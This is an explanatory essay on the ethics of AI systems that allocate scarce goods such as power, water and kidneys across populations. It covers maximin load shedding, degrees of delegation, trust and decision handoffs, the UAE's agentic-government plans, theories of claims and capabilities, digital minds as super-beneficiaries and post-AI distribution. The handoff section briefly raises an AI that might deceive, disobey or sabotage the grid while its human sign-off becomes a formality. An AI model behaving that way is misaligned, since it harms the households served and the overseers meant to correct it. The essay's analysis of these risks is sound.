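# The ethics of an advanced AI system that allocates resources across populations

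## What it means for an AI to allocate resources to a population

Resource allocation is the division of a limited supply among people who could each use some of it. Hospitals allocate organs and intensive-care beds, city governments allocate public housing, and electricity companies allocate power when demand exceeds supply. The allocator is the person, committee or, possibly, AI system that decides who receives the resource. A directing body, such as a parliament, a ministry or a utility's board, usually sets the allocator's aims and limits.

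No AI system yet controls the supply of water, power, medicine, housing or money to a whole population. Governments and utilities use AI for parts of the work, such as forecasting demand and checking who qualifies for help. The United Arab Emirates has announced that it wants AI agents across half of its federal services. How much this matters morally depends on which parts of the work the AI does and who can overrule it.

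### Four steps in a power shortage

When a region's power stations cannot meet demand, utilities use load shedding, disconnecting some areas so that the rest of the grid keeps working. Someone has to choose which homes lose power and for how long, which takes four steps: setting an aim, predicting needs and effects, deciding who gets what, and delivering it.

Load shedding usually aims only to balance supply and demand, as *Fairly Wired* (Hartman, Baghel and Segal-Halevi, 2025) points out, and it rarely takes fairness into account. As a result, cuts that are optimal for the physics of the grid can fall unfairly on particular regions, a problem described in *Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization* (2024). A directing body could instead aim for the fewest household-hours without power, an equal risk of outage everywhere, or maximin, which means choosing the allocation whose worst-off person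 or group is best off.

An example from Hartman and colleagues shows the difference between maximising total hours of connection and maximising the hours of the worst-off household, known as maximin. Three households each need 2 kilowatts and the station can supply 4, so only two can have power at once. Household 2's line runs through household 1, so household 2 has power only when household 1 does. Household 3 has its own line. To maximise the total, the utility can serve households 1 and 2 all day and household 3 not at all, which gives two household-days. Maximin gives household 1 the whole day and households 2 and 3 half a day each, so every household gets some power and the total is still two household-days.

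Before the allocator can apply any aim, it has to predict how much power each household will want and what a cut would do there. A cut is a nuisance for most homes but an emergency for someone on an electric breathing machine. Hartman and colleagues simplify the problem by taking each household's demand as given and counting only hours of connection. A real utility has to estimate demand, and Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* that forecasting it is one of the main things utilities now use AI for.

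Deciding means turning the aim and the predictions into a schedule. Hartman and colleagues prove that finding the exact maximin schedule is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. Suppose supply is exactly half of total demand. To give every household power for half the day, the utility must split the households into two groups with exactly equal demand, and finding such a split among thousands of unequal households is a well-known intractable problem. For networks that branch like a tree, Hartman and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a schedule within any chosen margin of the best one in a reasonable time. Control-room staff could not do this by hand, which is one reason to give this step to a machine.

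Delivering electricity involves opening and closing switches, and some of this already happens without a person approving each action. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes AI systems that isolate faults on power lines and others that adjust the heating and cooling of large buildings. In RAND's model of one very cold week in Europe, the building controls more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10 percent.

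An AI can take over much of the predicting, deciding and delivering involved in allocation. It could also propose an aim, but choosing between giving everyone an equal risk of losing power and minimising the total hours lost means deciding what people are owed, which no forecast can settle. Engineers also make part of this choice, often without meaning to. For example, a program that counts every hour of electricity equally gives no priority to a home where someone relies on a breathing machine. RAND's article warns that an AI might divert energy away from older, less efficient homes if doing so would maximise grid performance.

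Most of the AI in this example is specialised. A forecasting model, for instance, only makes forecasts. Large language models are more general. Developers train them on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and they can then answer questions, interpret rules and write computer code. They also produce confident errors, or hallucinations, which AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* attributes to that same training in prediction. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an AI agent as a software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in some environment. Its actions might be searching a database, sending a message or running a program. An agent with access to a utility's customer records, scheduling software and switches could in principle handle a shortage by itself, from forecasting it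 to cutting off customers' power.

### Degrees of delegation

How much the utility hands over is a separate matter from how capable the system is. Four degrees are worth telling apart.

| Degree | In the power shortage | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| The AI advises | The AI suggests a schedule and staff write the real one | The decision |
| The AI decides, subject to sign-off | The AI's schedule takes effect once a manager approves it | A veto beforehand |
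| The AI decides, subject to appeal | The schedule takes effect at once and a household can contest it | Correction afterwards |
| The AI runs the infrastructure | The AI works the switches itself, minute by minute | The aim, and perhaps an off-switch |

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales like this one back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. Feng and colleagues grade AI agents by the user's role, which can be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An observer can only read the agent's activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. But the "user" on this scale is the party who asks the agent to do something. In a power shortage, the user is the utility, not the households that lose power. Appeal therefore needs its own place in the table, because it gives some control to the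 people affected by the allocation.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision. Even a very capable agent can be designed to ask before every step. They distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to carry out an intention, which depends partly on the agent's tools. A system that has access to every switch in the region but asks permission each time has high agency and low autonomy. Its low autonomy alone should not reassure us, since removing the request for permission might take only a small change to the software.

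Human sign-off can also become a formality without anyone deciding to drop it. Feng and colleagues worry that inattentive users will rubber-stamp decisions, and a large population makes this worse. Reading a schedule for a million households at one household per second would take a manager more than eleven days. If the shortage is due tonight, the manager will instead approve a summary, quite possibly one written by the AI.

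### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

*Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft essay from the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about advanced AI, makes a distinction that the table leaves out. In a trust handoff, people put an AI system in a position where it could seriously harm them, and so they depend on it not to. In a decision handoff, the AI makes the decisions, either formally or because the humans in charge approve whatever it recommends. The essay compares a decision handoff to a child king with a trusted vizier. The king's word is still law, but the way to predict whether the kingdom will go to war is to study the vizier.

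A decision handoff can happen without a trust handoff, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose an AI maintains the software in every substation but disconnects only the districts that human operators name. The operators still decide, but they trust the system with the whole grid. Now suppose an AI with no access to the grid drafts a disconnection schedule each evening, other software and human inspectors check it for sabotage, and the manager always signs. The utility has handed over the decisions but withheld most of its trust. The essay describes this second arrangement as hard to imagine at the scale of a whole society, and predicts that a decision handoff will come with a trust handoff or after it.

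Handing over trust and handing over decisions also call for different evidence. Before handing over trust, people need good reason to think that the system will not deceive or disobey them, but handing over decisions requires more than that. The essay compares the case to a board hiring a chief executive. A candidate can be perfectly honest and still have values or an appetite for risk that would lead the organisation in a direction the board does not want. An honest, obedient grid AI could likewise put too little weight on the breathing machine.

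One commenter on the essay objects that "trust handoff" is too vague to be useful. A company's employees could wreck the company if they all decided to, yet nobody says that the shareholders have handed them trust. The commenter would rather ask how much oversight there is, how good the checks and balances are, and how much power is concentrated in one AI instead of spread among several competing ones. This seems right about trust, which comes in degrees that a single term doesn't capture. The idea of a decision handoff is less open to this objection because it comes with a rough test, which is whether studying the software or the manager is more useful for predicting which districts will lose power tonight. Another commenter notes that a president who makes every decision personally, but bases those decisions on briefings written by an AI, may have handed over more than it appears. The same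 goes for a utility that still makes the decisions but leaves the predictions to an AI.

### How far governments have gone

The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan. On 23 April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that half of the federal government's sectors and services would move within two years to AI agents for "autonomous execution and decision-making". *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM, adds that the government will assess ministers and directors general on how well and how quickly they adopt the change. This gives officials a reason to approve what an agent proposes.

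The government's launches so far are more modest. The first agents, introduced in May, work in tax auditing, procurement, customer service and technical support. According to The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026), they mostly help staff, for example by verifying data or finding information for the person handling a call. In September the Cabinet unveiled an AI Advisor for itself, a set of 32 specialised assistants that analyse policies and legislation and give ministers recommendations, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026). On 25 November the Cabinet approved a full strategy and FedAI, a shared government platform for building agents. It also reviewed the rollout of Mira, an assistant through which anyone will be able to use government services from March 2027. Gokulan's *UAE's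 next AI leap* (2026) reports that 17 companies and other partners joined FedAI on 27 November.

In the terms of the table, nearly all of this is advice. The official wording has softened as well. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) gives the November target as models "supported by" agentic AI across half of government operations, and *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026) reports that officials at an August workshop worked from the principle "human leads, AI enables". In *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at Reem Finance, told Computer Weekly that 50 percent is achievable if it means AI-assisted services, mainly simple ones in high volume, but that problems of trust and accountability still hold back full autonomy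 in complex areas. So "half of government" could mean anything from a better help desk to handing decisions over to AI. None of the strategy's other targets, which include halving the time that operations take and improving the accuracy of outputs by 90 percent, concerns who receives what.

On 9 July 2026, China's Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security issued opinions setting out the main uses of AI that the state wants to see in employment services and social security, according to Trivium China's *Labor regulator addresses AI’s role in HR and social security* (2026). This official guidance shows what the state wants local offices to do, but it is weak evidence of how much they have delegated to AI.

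OECD's *Effective use of AI in Social Security* finds that social security agencies in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, use AI largely for client support, back-office work and fraud detection. One of its cases is similar to the power shortage. A 2015 law in Catalonia requires energy companies to keep up a basic supply to customers who cannot pay and who meet certain criteria, such as low income. Each month the companies send municipalities a list of customers in arrears. Civil servants upload the list to a shared system, which gathers data on each household, applies fixed rules and reports whether the household qualifies. Before the system existed, by one estimate, more than half of eligible households were missing out, largely because of the paperwork. The system still needs people to run it, mainly because the law requires households to consent to the use of their data.

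### What changes when one system serves millions

The Catalan system also makes decisions more consistent. Municipalities used to apply the law in different ways, but those on the system now use the same criteria and data sources. This is fairer, but it also changes how errors are distributed. If a thousand caseworkers each have a 2 percent chance of misreading a rule, about twenty will misread it, and a family refused in one town may notice that a similar family in the next town got help. If one system with the same 2 percent chance applies the rule instead, the expected number of wrong refusals stays the same, and most likely there will be none. But if the system does misread the rule, every family in that position loses out, and the mistake is harder to notice because no similar family got help. Once the mistake is found, though, one correction fixes the rule everywhere.

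Speed makes such errors harder to catch. RAND's article describes power grids that now operate by the second, much faster than human operators can respond, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that people may be unable to oversee agents that work at such speed and scale, or to reverse their actions. Mixing fast and slow decision-makers also causes problems. In thousands of simulations by RAND researchers, a power grid's performance began to decline as more of its operators acquired AI, because the operators without it struggled to understand the others' unexpected moves.

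An AI system that allocates resources also creates dependence. A shopper who dislikes one store's software can go to another store, but a household has one power line and usually one water main. Staff who no longer draw up schedules will lose the skill, and after some years the utility may be unable to ration power without the system. The utility may not understand the system either. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why.

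A population that relied on an AI for essentials would therefore need answers to three questions, preferably before the reliance began. What does each person have a right to expect when there is not enough for everyone? Would an AI system provide that, given what it can know about people's needs and how today's models behave? And who may direct the system, and correct it when it is wrong?

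## Who has a claim, and to what

A utility short of electricity can have several reasons to keep a particular house connected. The woman who lives there may depend on a breathing machine, have paid for a guaranteed supply, and be the only plumber on a street where the pipes are freezing. The utility wrongs her if it ignores her need for the breathing machine, but not if it ignores her plumbing, even though her neighbours would lose out. The philosopher John Broome uses "claim" only for reasons like her need for the breathing machine, where the allocator owes the person herself a duty to provide the good.

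Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* describes two requirements that claims place on an allocator, which are to satisfy them and to do so in proportion to their strength. Broome counts only the second as fairness, so fairness depends entirely on how people do compared with one another. *How to be absolutely fair Part I* (Wintein and Heilmann, 2024) gives the example of Romeo, who owes Abram 20 and Benvolio 60 but has only 40 left. He promised to repay both, so their claims are equally strong, and he should pay each man half of what he is owed, which is 10 for Abram and 30 for Benvolio. In Broome's sense, though, paying them 5 and 15, or nothing at all, would be just as fair.

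Wintein and Heilmann think this is incomplete because Abram is still 10 short, which is unfair to him however much Benvolio receives. They therefore count meeting claims in full as part of fairness, and give it priority over proportionality when the two conflict. Broome accepts that people should get what they are owed but treats this as a matter of justice rather than fairness, according to Korte and Mullins's interview with him, *A Clean Sweep* (2025). On either view, a utility that could supply only half of a city would do wrong by blacking out all of it, even though it would be treating everyone equally.

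Many goods can't be split like Romeo's money. If two patients have equal claims to one ventilator, one of them must go without. Broome proposes a lottery, which at least gives them equal chances. Piller points out that a lottery is only second best in fairness, because leaving the ventilator unused would treat the patients more equally still. The hospital should hold the lottery anyway, since saving someone matters more than that extra fairness. Hospitals might really do this. Elster, in his lecture *Taming Chance*, mentions administrators deciding to allocate kidneys by lot.

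### Grounds for a claim

Broome gives no complete list of what creates a claim, but he mentions needs, rights such as property rights, and debts of gratitude. Need alone isn't always enough to create a claim. In Piller's example, someone who needs an onion for dinner may have a claim on a neighbour he has helped in the past, but hardly anyone else owes him one. Supplying people is a water company's job, however, so a customer's need for drinking water comes much closer to being a claim on the company.

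Contribution can also create a claim. Wintein and Heilmann imagine that Anna worked one day a week on a joint project and Beta three, and that the project is now worth 20. Beta's claim is three times as strong, so Anna should get 5 and Beta 15. Contribution is easy to measure in this example but much harder across a society. In the 1960s, a committee in Seattle relied heavily on patients' "social worth" to decide who would receive dialysis. Das (2022), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, cites the committee as a warning because it gave great weight to economic status and so reproduced its members' biases.

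A claim can rest on prior holdings, as when a farmer already has a legal right to river water, or on membership, as when a city serves its own residents first. Exposure to risk is a less familiar basis. People who live below a dam face the danger that it will burst, whether or not they use its electricity, so it seems fair that they get something in return.

Expected benefit is the most disputed basis for a claim, because a person can stand to gain a great deal that nobody owes her. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who will both die tonight without it. One is 25 and could expect another fifty years with it, and the other is 75 and could expect eight. Their need is the same, but the younger patient would gain about six times as many years. Piller argues that the answer depends on what the patients have a claim to. If people have a claim to a reasonably long life, the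 younger patient's is stronger, since the older one has already had most of what he was owed. If sick people have a claim to treatment, the two claims are equal and the hospital should toss a coin, unless the extra years of life are important enough to justify being unfair.

### Resources, welfare or capabilities

Before an allocator can compare needs or benefits, it has to choose a measure of advantage, which is what it compares people's shares of. Disability shows why the choice matters. *Fairness versus doing the most good* (Broome, 1994) uses Oregon's plan for rationing medical care, and its treatment of disabilities, as an example of fairness conflicting with doing the most good. The best-known argument about measures, from the economist Amartya Sen's lecture *Equality of What?* (1979), also relies on the example of a disabled person.

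Sen compares a disabled man with a "pleasure-wizard" who gets twice as much welfare from the same income. Suppose there are 100 units of income to divide between them, the wizard's welfare is the square root of his income, and the disabled man's is half the square root of his.

| Aim | Disabled man's income | Wizard's income | Their welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total welfare | 20 | 80 | 2.2 and 8.9 |
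| Equal resources | 50 | 50 | 3.5 and 7.1 |
| Equal welfare | 80 | 20 | 4.5 and 4.5 |

If the aim is to maximise total welfare, the disabled man loses twice, because he gets less welfare from each unit of income and therefore receives fewer units. Sen accepts that disabled people may instead gain more from extra income, in which case maximising total welfare would favour them, but he argues that nothing guarantees this.

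Dividing resources equally avoids this result but ignores the disability. Sen mainly criticises the philosopher John Rawls, who measures advantage in "primary goods" such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth. Rawls had a good reason not to use welfare as the measure. An allocator that equalises welfare gives more money to someone who is miserable without champagne than to someone content with beer, and Rawls thinks people are responsible for their own tastes. That reason doesn't apply to disability, because nobody chooses to need a wheelchair. Rawls replied that hard cases can distract our moral judgement by making us think of people whose fate arouses pity. Sen answers that the differences are everywhere, since health, climate, location, work and even body size affect what people can do with the same goods.

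Equal welfare seems the best option for the disabled man only if he is less happy than others. Sen then supposes that he is as happy as anyone else, because he has a cheerful disposition or expects little from life. He no longer has a claim based on low welfare, yet he still can't get up the stairs. If he still has a claim to help, something other than happiness or goods must explain it. Sen proposes basic capabilities, meaning the ability to do basic things such as move about, eat properly, find shelter and take part in the life of the community. Suppose the man needs a wheelchair and a ramp, costing 30 units, to get around as easily as the wizard does. Whatever the man's mood, an allocator concerned with mobility would pay for those first and then split the other 70 units equally, giving him 65 in all and the wizard 35.

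In the power shortage, giving each household the same number of kilowatt-hours would be equality of resources. Asking customers how upset they would be about a power cut is a crude measure of welfare, and it favours people who complain. A capability measure is based on what each household could still do during the cut, so the household with the breathing machine comes first.

Sen admits that his measure has problems. An allocator has to decide how much mobility is worth a given amount of nutrition, and Sen expects the weights to depend partly on each society's conventions. A system serving several cultures would therefore need more than one set of weights, or a defence of the set it used. Some people would also need enormous resources to gain a little capability, and without a limit, their claims could absorb the whole budget. The philosopher Andrew Williams reports that Rawls thought it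 obvious that we have duties to all human beings, however severe their disabilities, but was unsure how much weight those duties carry. Sen doesn't settle this either, and presents basic capability as only a partial guide to equality. It still seems better than its rivals as a guide to what an essential service is for, because people want water and power mainly for what they can do with them.

### Why kidneys, housing and school places follow different principles

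Institutions rarely start from a general theory of justice. Draft boards, transplant teams and admissions offices work out their own rules, and the political theorist Jon Elster calls the result "local justice". His book *Local Justice* includes examples from adoption agencies and prisons.

Das turns three of the principles that such institutions follow into formulas. Suppose one place on a programme would raise Ines from 10 to 30 on some scale of well-being, Omar from 40 to 75 and Lena from 80 to 90. Ines gets the place if it goes to whoever has the greatest need, Omar if it goes to whoever gains most, and Lena if it goes to whoever will end up best off, even though the programme helps her least. Homelessness services in most of the United States follow the first principle, giving priority to the most vulnerable people. Medics in wartime follow the second, treating the wounded they can help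 most before those who will recover anyway and those they cannot save. Some selective public schools follow the third, admitting the pupils who will do best afterwards even if the school adds little.

Giving each kidney to the patient in whom it will last longest gets the most out of a scarce supply, but some patients would have almost no chance of receiving one. *Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Kidney Allocation* describes every national system as a compromise between that aim and giving each patient a comparable opportunity. When Roth (1993) reviewed *Local Justice*, the American system awarded points for medical factors, such as tissue match, and for time on the waiting list.

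Elster found no short set of principles behind all this variety, but one explanation for some of it is whether an institution can serve more people by giving each of them less. An essay from the Theopolis Institute, a Christian study centre, quotes his comparison of nursery schools in France and Norway. France admits every child, which it could not afford if it had to meet Norway's standards for staff and space. Kidneys can't be divided among more patients in this way. Elster adds another explanation for Norway's standards, which is that teachers, and parents whose children already have places, have an interest in keeping them high.

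Public feeling matters too. Transplanting organs earlier, into less sick patients, might produce better results overall. Das explains that hospitals still commonly treat the sickest first because people would otherwise feel that society could abandon them. He also studied, with Nguyen and Garnett, how much total benefit a hospital or agency loses by following a particular rule. The loss is often smaller when priority goes to those who gain most than when it goes to the most vulnerable. This may be why societies accept giving priority to those who gain most in short emergencies, despite the fear of abandonment.

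People also change their behavior in response to allocation rules. Roth describes American doctors who put unborn babies on the list for heart transplants so they would build up waiting time. Waiting time had been a reasonable guide to need, since most patients get sicker as they wait, but many of these babies would not begin to suffer from the defect until birth. The transplant authorities had to change the rules.

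If one AI system allocated kidneys, housing and school places by a single formula, it would discard differences between their rules that often exist for good reasons. But keeping every local rule also has a drawback, because, as Das notes, a series of locally just decisions can add up to a serious problem for one group. A family might narrowly miss out on housing, then a school place, then childcare, without staff at any office knowing about the other refusals. A central system could detect the pattern, and its directing body could then decide whether three near misses strengthen the family's next claim.

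### Whose interests count

All of this assumes it is settled whose claims the allocator should consider. Eligibility is usually limited to citizens, but most grounds for a claim don't depend on citizenship. A resident who isn't a citizen needs as much water as her neighbours and pays the same rates for it, so if claims rest on need or contribution, her citizenship status is irrelevant. It matters only if membership is itself a ground for a claim and citizenship is the right test of membership, which is hard to defend for something as basic as water.

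Foreigners who live elsewhere are a harder case. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, observe that states are usually more generous to their own citizens than to foreigners who are poorer and would benefit more. One defence is that people owe more to those who share their community and social life, which would include a non-citizen neighbour but give less weight to a stranger overseas. This defence can also be used to exclude people in order to preserve equality among members. Elster, as quoted by the Theopolis Institute, describes a Norwegian argument that the country should not admit foreign workers unless they can reach the same standard of living as everyone else. Workers who would gladly accept a lower standard would then be kept out and get nothing.

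It seems that an allocator can have strong reasons to leave water in an aquifer for the people who will need it in 2150, even if nobody in particular has a claim to it yet. A claim belongs to a particular person, but those people do not exist yet, and choices made now will affect who gets born. Some philosophers hold that we have duties only to people who exist. Shulman and Bostrom quote Jan Narveson's slogan that morality "is about making people happy, not making happy people". Taken strictly, this view implies that nobody has any moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, and most people reject it for that reason.

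Animals exist now and can suffer from an allocation, for example when a city takes so much water that a river dries up. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine a planner who cares mostly about people's wish for cheap meat and only slightly about animals. In a poor society, the planner permits factory farming. As the society grows richer, giving up factory farming costs relatively less, until even a slight concern for animals is enough to restrict it. A planner who gives animals no weight would never restrict it for their sake, however rich the society became.

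### Digital minds and the utility monster

Digital minds are the most speculative candidates. These are computer-based minds that might have experiences, desires or other features that make their interests matter morally. Shulman and Bostrom assume such minds are possible and ask what they would be entitled to. They coin the word "super-beneficiary" for a being that gets far more well-being than a human does from the same resources.

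"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" describes nine ways in which a digital mind could become a "super-beneficiary", a being that gets far more well-being from resources than a human does. Some of these don't require an unusual psychology. A digital mind might be cheap to run because it needs no food, housing or medicine. It might run thousands of times faster than a brain and so fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. It could also be copied, so a small population might become enormous within a human lifetime. Other ways depend on a theory of well-being. If well-being is pleasure, engineers could remove the boredom and tolerance that limit human enjoyment. If it is getting what you want, they could build minds with wishes that are very easy to satisfy, such as the wish that at least fourteen stars exist.

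Shulman and Bostrom give an example in which the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could keep ten digital minds running for a year, which is 120 months of life instead of one. If a month of life has the same value in each case, an allocator that maximises total well-being should give the energy to the digital minds, and should keep doing so until no people are left.

The philosopher Robert Nozick used a similar conclusion in 1974 to object to utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being. He imagined "utility monsters" who gain vastly more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Utilitarians would apparently have to sacrifice everyone to the monster. Derek Parfit replied that nobody can imagine a life millions of times better than the best human life, so our reaction to the monster is hard to trust. But he added that huge numbers of ordinary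 lives can produce the same total, and we can imagine those. Digital minds could make that version a practical problem, since software is easy to copy.

Nicholas Agar argues that people have reason not to create beings with such strong claims. This avoids the problem only if nobody creates them. The view that we have duties only to people who already exist leads to a similar conclusion, but it has unwelcome implications for climate change and doesn't solve the problem once digital minds exist.

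Another reply is that people have rights, so the state may not take what a person owns just because someone else would enjoy it more and the total would rise. Shulman and Bostrom accept that this rules out the wholesale transfer of human property, but they argue that ordinary principles of equal treatment still cause problems. Suppose a government pays every citizen a basic income and digital minds qualify as citizens. If the digital minds multiply quickly, an equal payment to each citizen has to fall below what a human needs to survive. If the government instead pays for equal benefits, most of the money goes to the minds that are cheapest to keep alive.

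Broome's account of claims helps to separate the two versions of the problem. The single monster would benefit greatly from more resources, but that doesn't automatically give it a strong claim to them. Piller remarks that we don't think a generally contented person has a stronger claim than a less contented one, and a being capable of immense bliss is much like the contented person. Measuring capabilities instead of pleasure weakens the monster's claim further. But neither argument does much to weaken the claims of a billion modest digital minds that each need a little electricity to stay alive. Each has an ordinary claim based on need, as a human in danger would. So the number of minds threatens human shares more than the intensity of their pleasures does.

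There may be a case for limiting how fast anyone can create new claimants. Shulman and Bostrom imagine people producing a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Societies would surely restrict this, perhaps by making parents set aside enough money in advance to support each child. A similar rule for digital minds would not treat them as inferior, since it would apply to anyone who could reproduce that fast. Simply favouring humans is harder to justify. Past societies used similar arguments to excuse oppressing other groups, and a principle of favouring one's own community might favour an AI colleague over a human stranger.

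Shulman and Bostrom also propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries receive 99.99 percent of resources and humans 0.01 percent. To a utilitarian, this is almost as good as giving the digital minds everything. Humans could still be rich, but only if the economy had grown enormously. It would have to expand 10,000-fold for 0.01 percent to equal the whole of today's output. Even then, humans would depend on a far larger and more capable population to keep honouring the deal. Shulman and Bostrom regard keeping such an arrangement stable as the greater challenge. They suggest creating digital minds that want to uphold it, which raises the question of whether it is right to engineer someone's consent.

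### Four circumstances that could change what people are owed

Bostrom and colleagues identify four special circumstances of the transition to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities across the board. They ask how these circumstances should shift people's views about allocation, whatever those views are now, and don't defend a theory of justice.

The transition to advanced AI could endanger everyone. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would die with everyone else if it went catastrophically wrong. Some argue that fairness therefore requires that she also share in the gains if it goes well. Her claim rests on her exposure to the risk, so she would have it even if she were rich. They warn against applying the principle too broadly, because making innovators pay for every risk while ignoring the benefits they create for others would discourage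 useful experiments.

AI could also change who holds wealth and power. Ownership of capital is more unequal than wages, so inequality will probably rise if AI replaces labour and more income goes to capital. Whoever builds the first superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage, and automated security could let a regime survive without public support. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that a reasonable degree of continuity with the present is desirable, though this appeals more to people who have something to lose. They acknowledge that the poor would gain on average if everyone swapped places at random. They add that people who want to help the poor usually want to reduce inequality rather than to have a few of the poor trade places with the rich.

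Nobody yet knows who will win, which makes a kind of insurance attractive. An extra dollar is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, so most people should prefer a guaranteed share of the gains to a small chance of owning everything. Bostrom and colleagues think the same is true of power. Most people would rather control their own life for certain than have a 10 percent chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90 percent chance of controlling none. (Rawls used a more extreme kind of ignorance to argue for maximin.) The argument weakens once some country or company thinks it is likely to win, because it then has less reason to agree to share.

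The last circumstance is abundance. Bostrom and colleagues imagine an economy so large that 5 percent of world output could pay everyone $40,000 a year. Paying that to the 2018 population of 7.6 billion would cost about $304 trillion a year, so world output would have to be about $6.1 quadrillion. In 2017 it was $81 trillion at market exchange rates, or $128 trillion adjusted for price differences between countries. The economy would therefore have to grow about 75-fold by the first measure or 48-fold by the second. Five percent of 2017 output at market rates would have paid each person about $530 a year.

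Growth of that size is roughly six doublings. World output per person has recently doubled about every 35 years, so six doublings would take about two centuries at that pace. Bostrom and colleagues cite the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that output could double every year or even every month once machines reach human-level intelligence. The promise therefore depends almost entirely on AI greatly speeding up growth. The calculation also leaves out the futuristic healthcare and other services in their scenario, and it assumes that all the recipients are human. If digital minds qualified for the same payment and outnumbered people nine to one, the economy would need to be ten times larger again.

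If such growth happens, generosity becomes very cheap. Bostrom and colleagues argue that the priority would then be to ensure that whoever controls the wealth gives away something rather than nothing. If a state could end world poverty with 0.1 percent of its output, it would do far more good by going from zero to 0.1 percent than by going from 1 percent to 10. They call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for a very small quantity.

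### Land, status and power

Some goods stay scarce even as an economy grows. If a town has 1,000 homes near the sea and 1,200 households that want one, giving every household $40,000 raises the price and still leaves 200 households without one. Builders can add homes, but the coastline limits how many can be near the sea. Status is similarly scarce, because people cannot all rank above one another. Shulman and Bostrom call the pleasure people take in status or in power over others "structurally scarce". Epsilon-magnanimity doesn't cover these goods, because it applies only to things that a small fraction of a large economy can fully provide.

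The other claims depend most on power. People can live well without a sea view, but their income isn't secure if someone else can cancel it. This risk is central to Huang and Manning's case against relying on a basic income in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*. They argue that by the time people need a basic income, the owners of AI may be powerful enough to avoid the taxes that would fund it. Workers would have lost much of their bargaining power, because businesses would no longer need their labour and governments would no longer depend on their taxes. Citizens would then become clients of the state, hoping it did not cut their payments.

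Huang and Manning prefer "predistribution", which means spreading skills and income-producing property widely before wealth becomes concentrated. Their suggestions include a national fund that owns shares in AI companies and an allowance of computing power for every citizen. A trucking company might hand over some of its shares in return for permission to run driverless trucks, so that the drivers it replaces would own part of the company. They cite the precedent of Norway, which asserted its rights over North Sea oil at the outset and now taxes oil at 78 percent to build a national fund. They accept that a basic income could achieve some of the same goals if it came early enough for people to invest in themselves.

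This argument is strongest on timing, because it is easier to agree on shares before anyone knows how much they are worth. Bostrom and colleagues find insurance attractive for the same reason. Ownership by itself offers less protection than Huang and Manning suggest. A share in an AI company is valuable only while courts enforce it, and a company or government powerful enough to ignore tax law could probably ignore shareholders too. Shares without votes also provide income but no control, so a household that owned part of the system allocating its water would still need a way to hold that system accountable.

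## Adding up gains and losses across people

Almost any plan for sharing out water or power leaves some people better off and others worse off than a rival plan would. To choose between plans, an allocator needs a way to weigh one person's gain against another's loss, even if it has exact information about what each person would get and how good that would be for them.

Economists combine gains and losses across people with a social welfare function, a formula that turns everyone's levels of advantage into one score for ranking allocations. Adler's *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy* describes two steps. An analyst first turns each possible outcome of a policy into a list of numbers, one for each person's lifetime well-being, and then applies a rule that ranks the lists. The numbers have to be comparable between people, so that a score of 60 means the same level of well-being for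 a farmer as for a banker. The examples below use welfare as the measure of advantage, but the formulas work equally well with a capability score.

### Three plans for ten million people

A hypothetical region has 6 million people in a city, 3 million in towns and 1 million in the highlands. Its water and power authority has three plans, which would give each person the following levels of welfare.

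| | City (6 million) | Towns (3 million) | Highlands (1 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Plan B | 72 | 65 | 45 |
| Plan C | 66 | 62 | 60 |

For utilitarians, from Jeremy Bentham to the economist John Harsanyi, plan A comes first because it has the largest total. Switching from A to B would cost the city 48 million units and give everyone else only 40 million, and for a utilitarian it makes no difference that the highlanders start from 20. (Nozick's utility monster exploits the same indifference.)

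On the priority view, a gain matters more the worse off the person who gets it. The view adds up g(w) across people, where w is a person's welfare and g is a concave function, meaning one that rises ever more slowly. Derek Parfit made the view prominent in a 1991 lecture, and Matthew Adler and Nils Holtug have since defended it. If g is the square root, a small gain to someone at 20 counts twice as much as the same gain to someone at 80. If g is the logarithm, it counts four times as much. An allocator that adopts the priority view therefore still has to decide how much priority to give the worse off. Both functions rank plan B first here, but one ranks A last and the other ranks C last. Only an extreme version of the view ranks C first. Even if g is −1/w³, which makes a small gain at 20 count 256 times as much as one at 80, B still narrowly beats C.

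Maximin favours C, where the worst-off people are at 60. Rawls defends a version of maximin for a society's main institutions, though he applies it to primary goods rather than welfare.

Harry Frankfurt and Roger Crisp defend a sufficiency threshold, a level that everyone should reach before gains above it count for much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives a version in which the allocator first compares plans by people's welfare up to the threshold, giving priority to the worse off, and considers welfare above it only to break ties. Plans B and C tie at a threshold of 40 because both bring everyone up to it, so B wins on its higher total welfare, but C would win if the threshold were 50.

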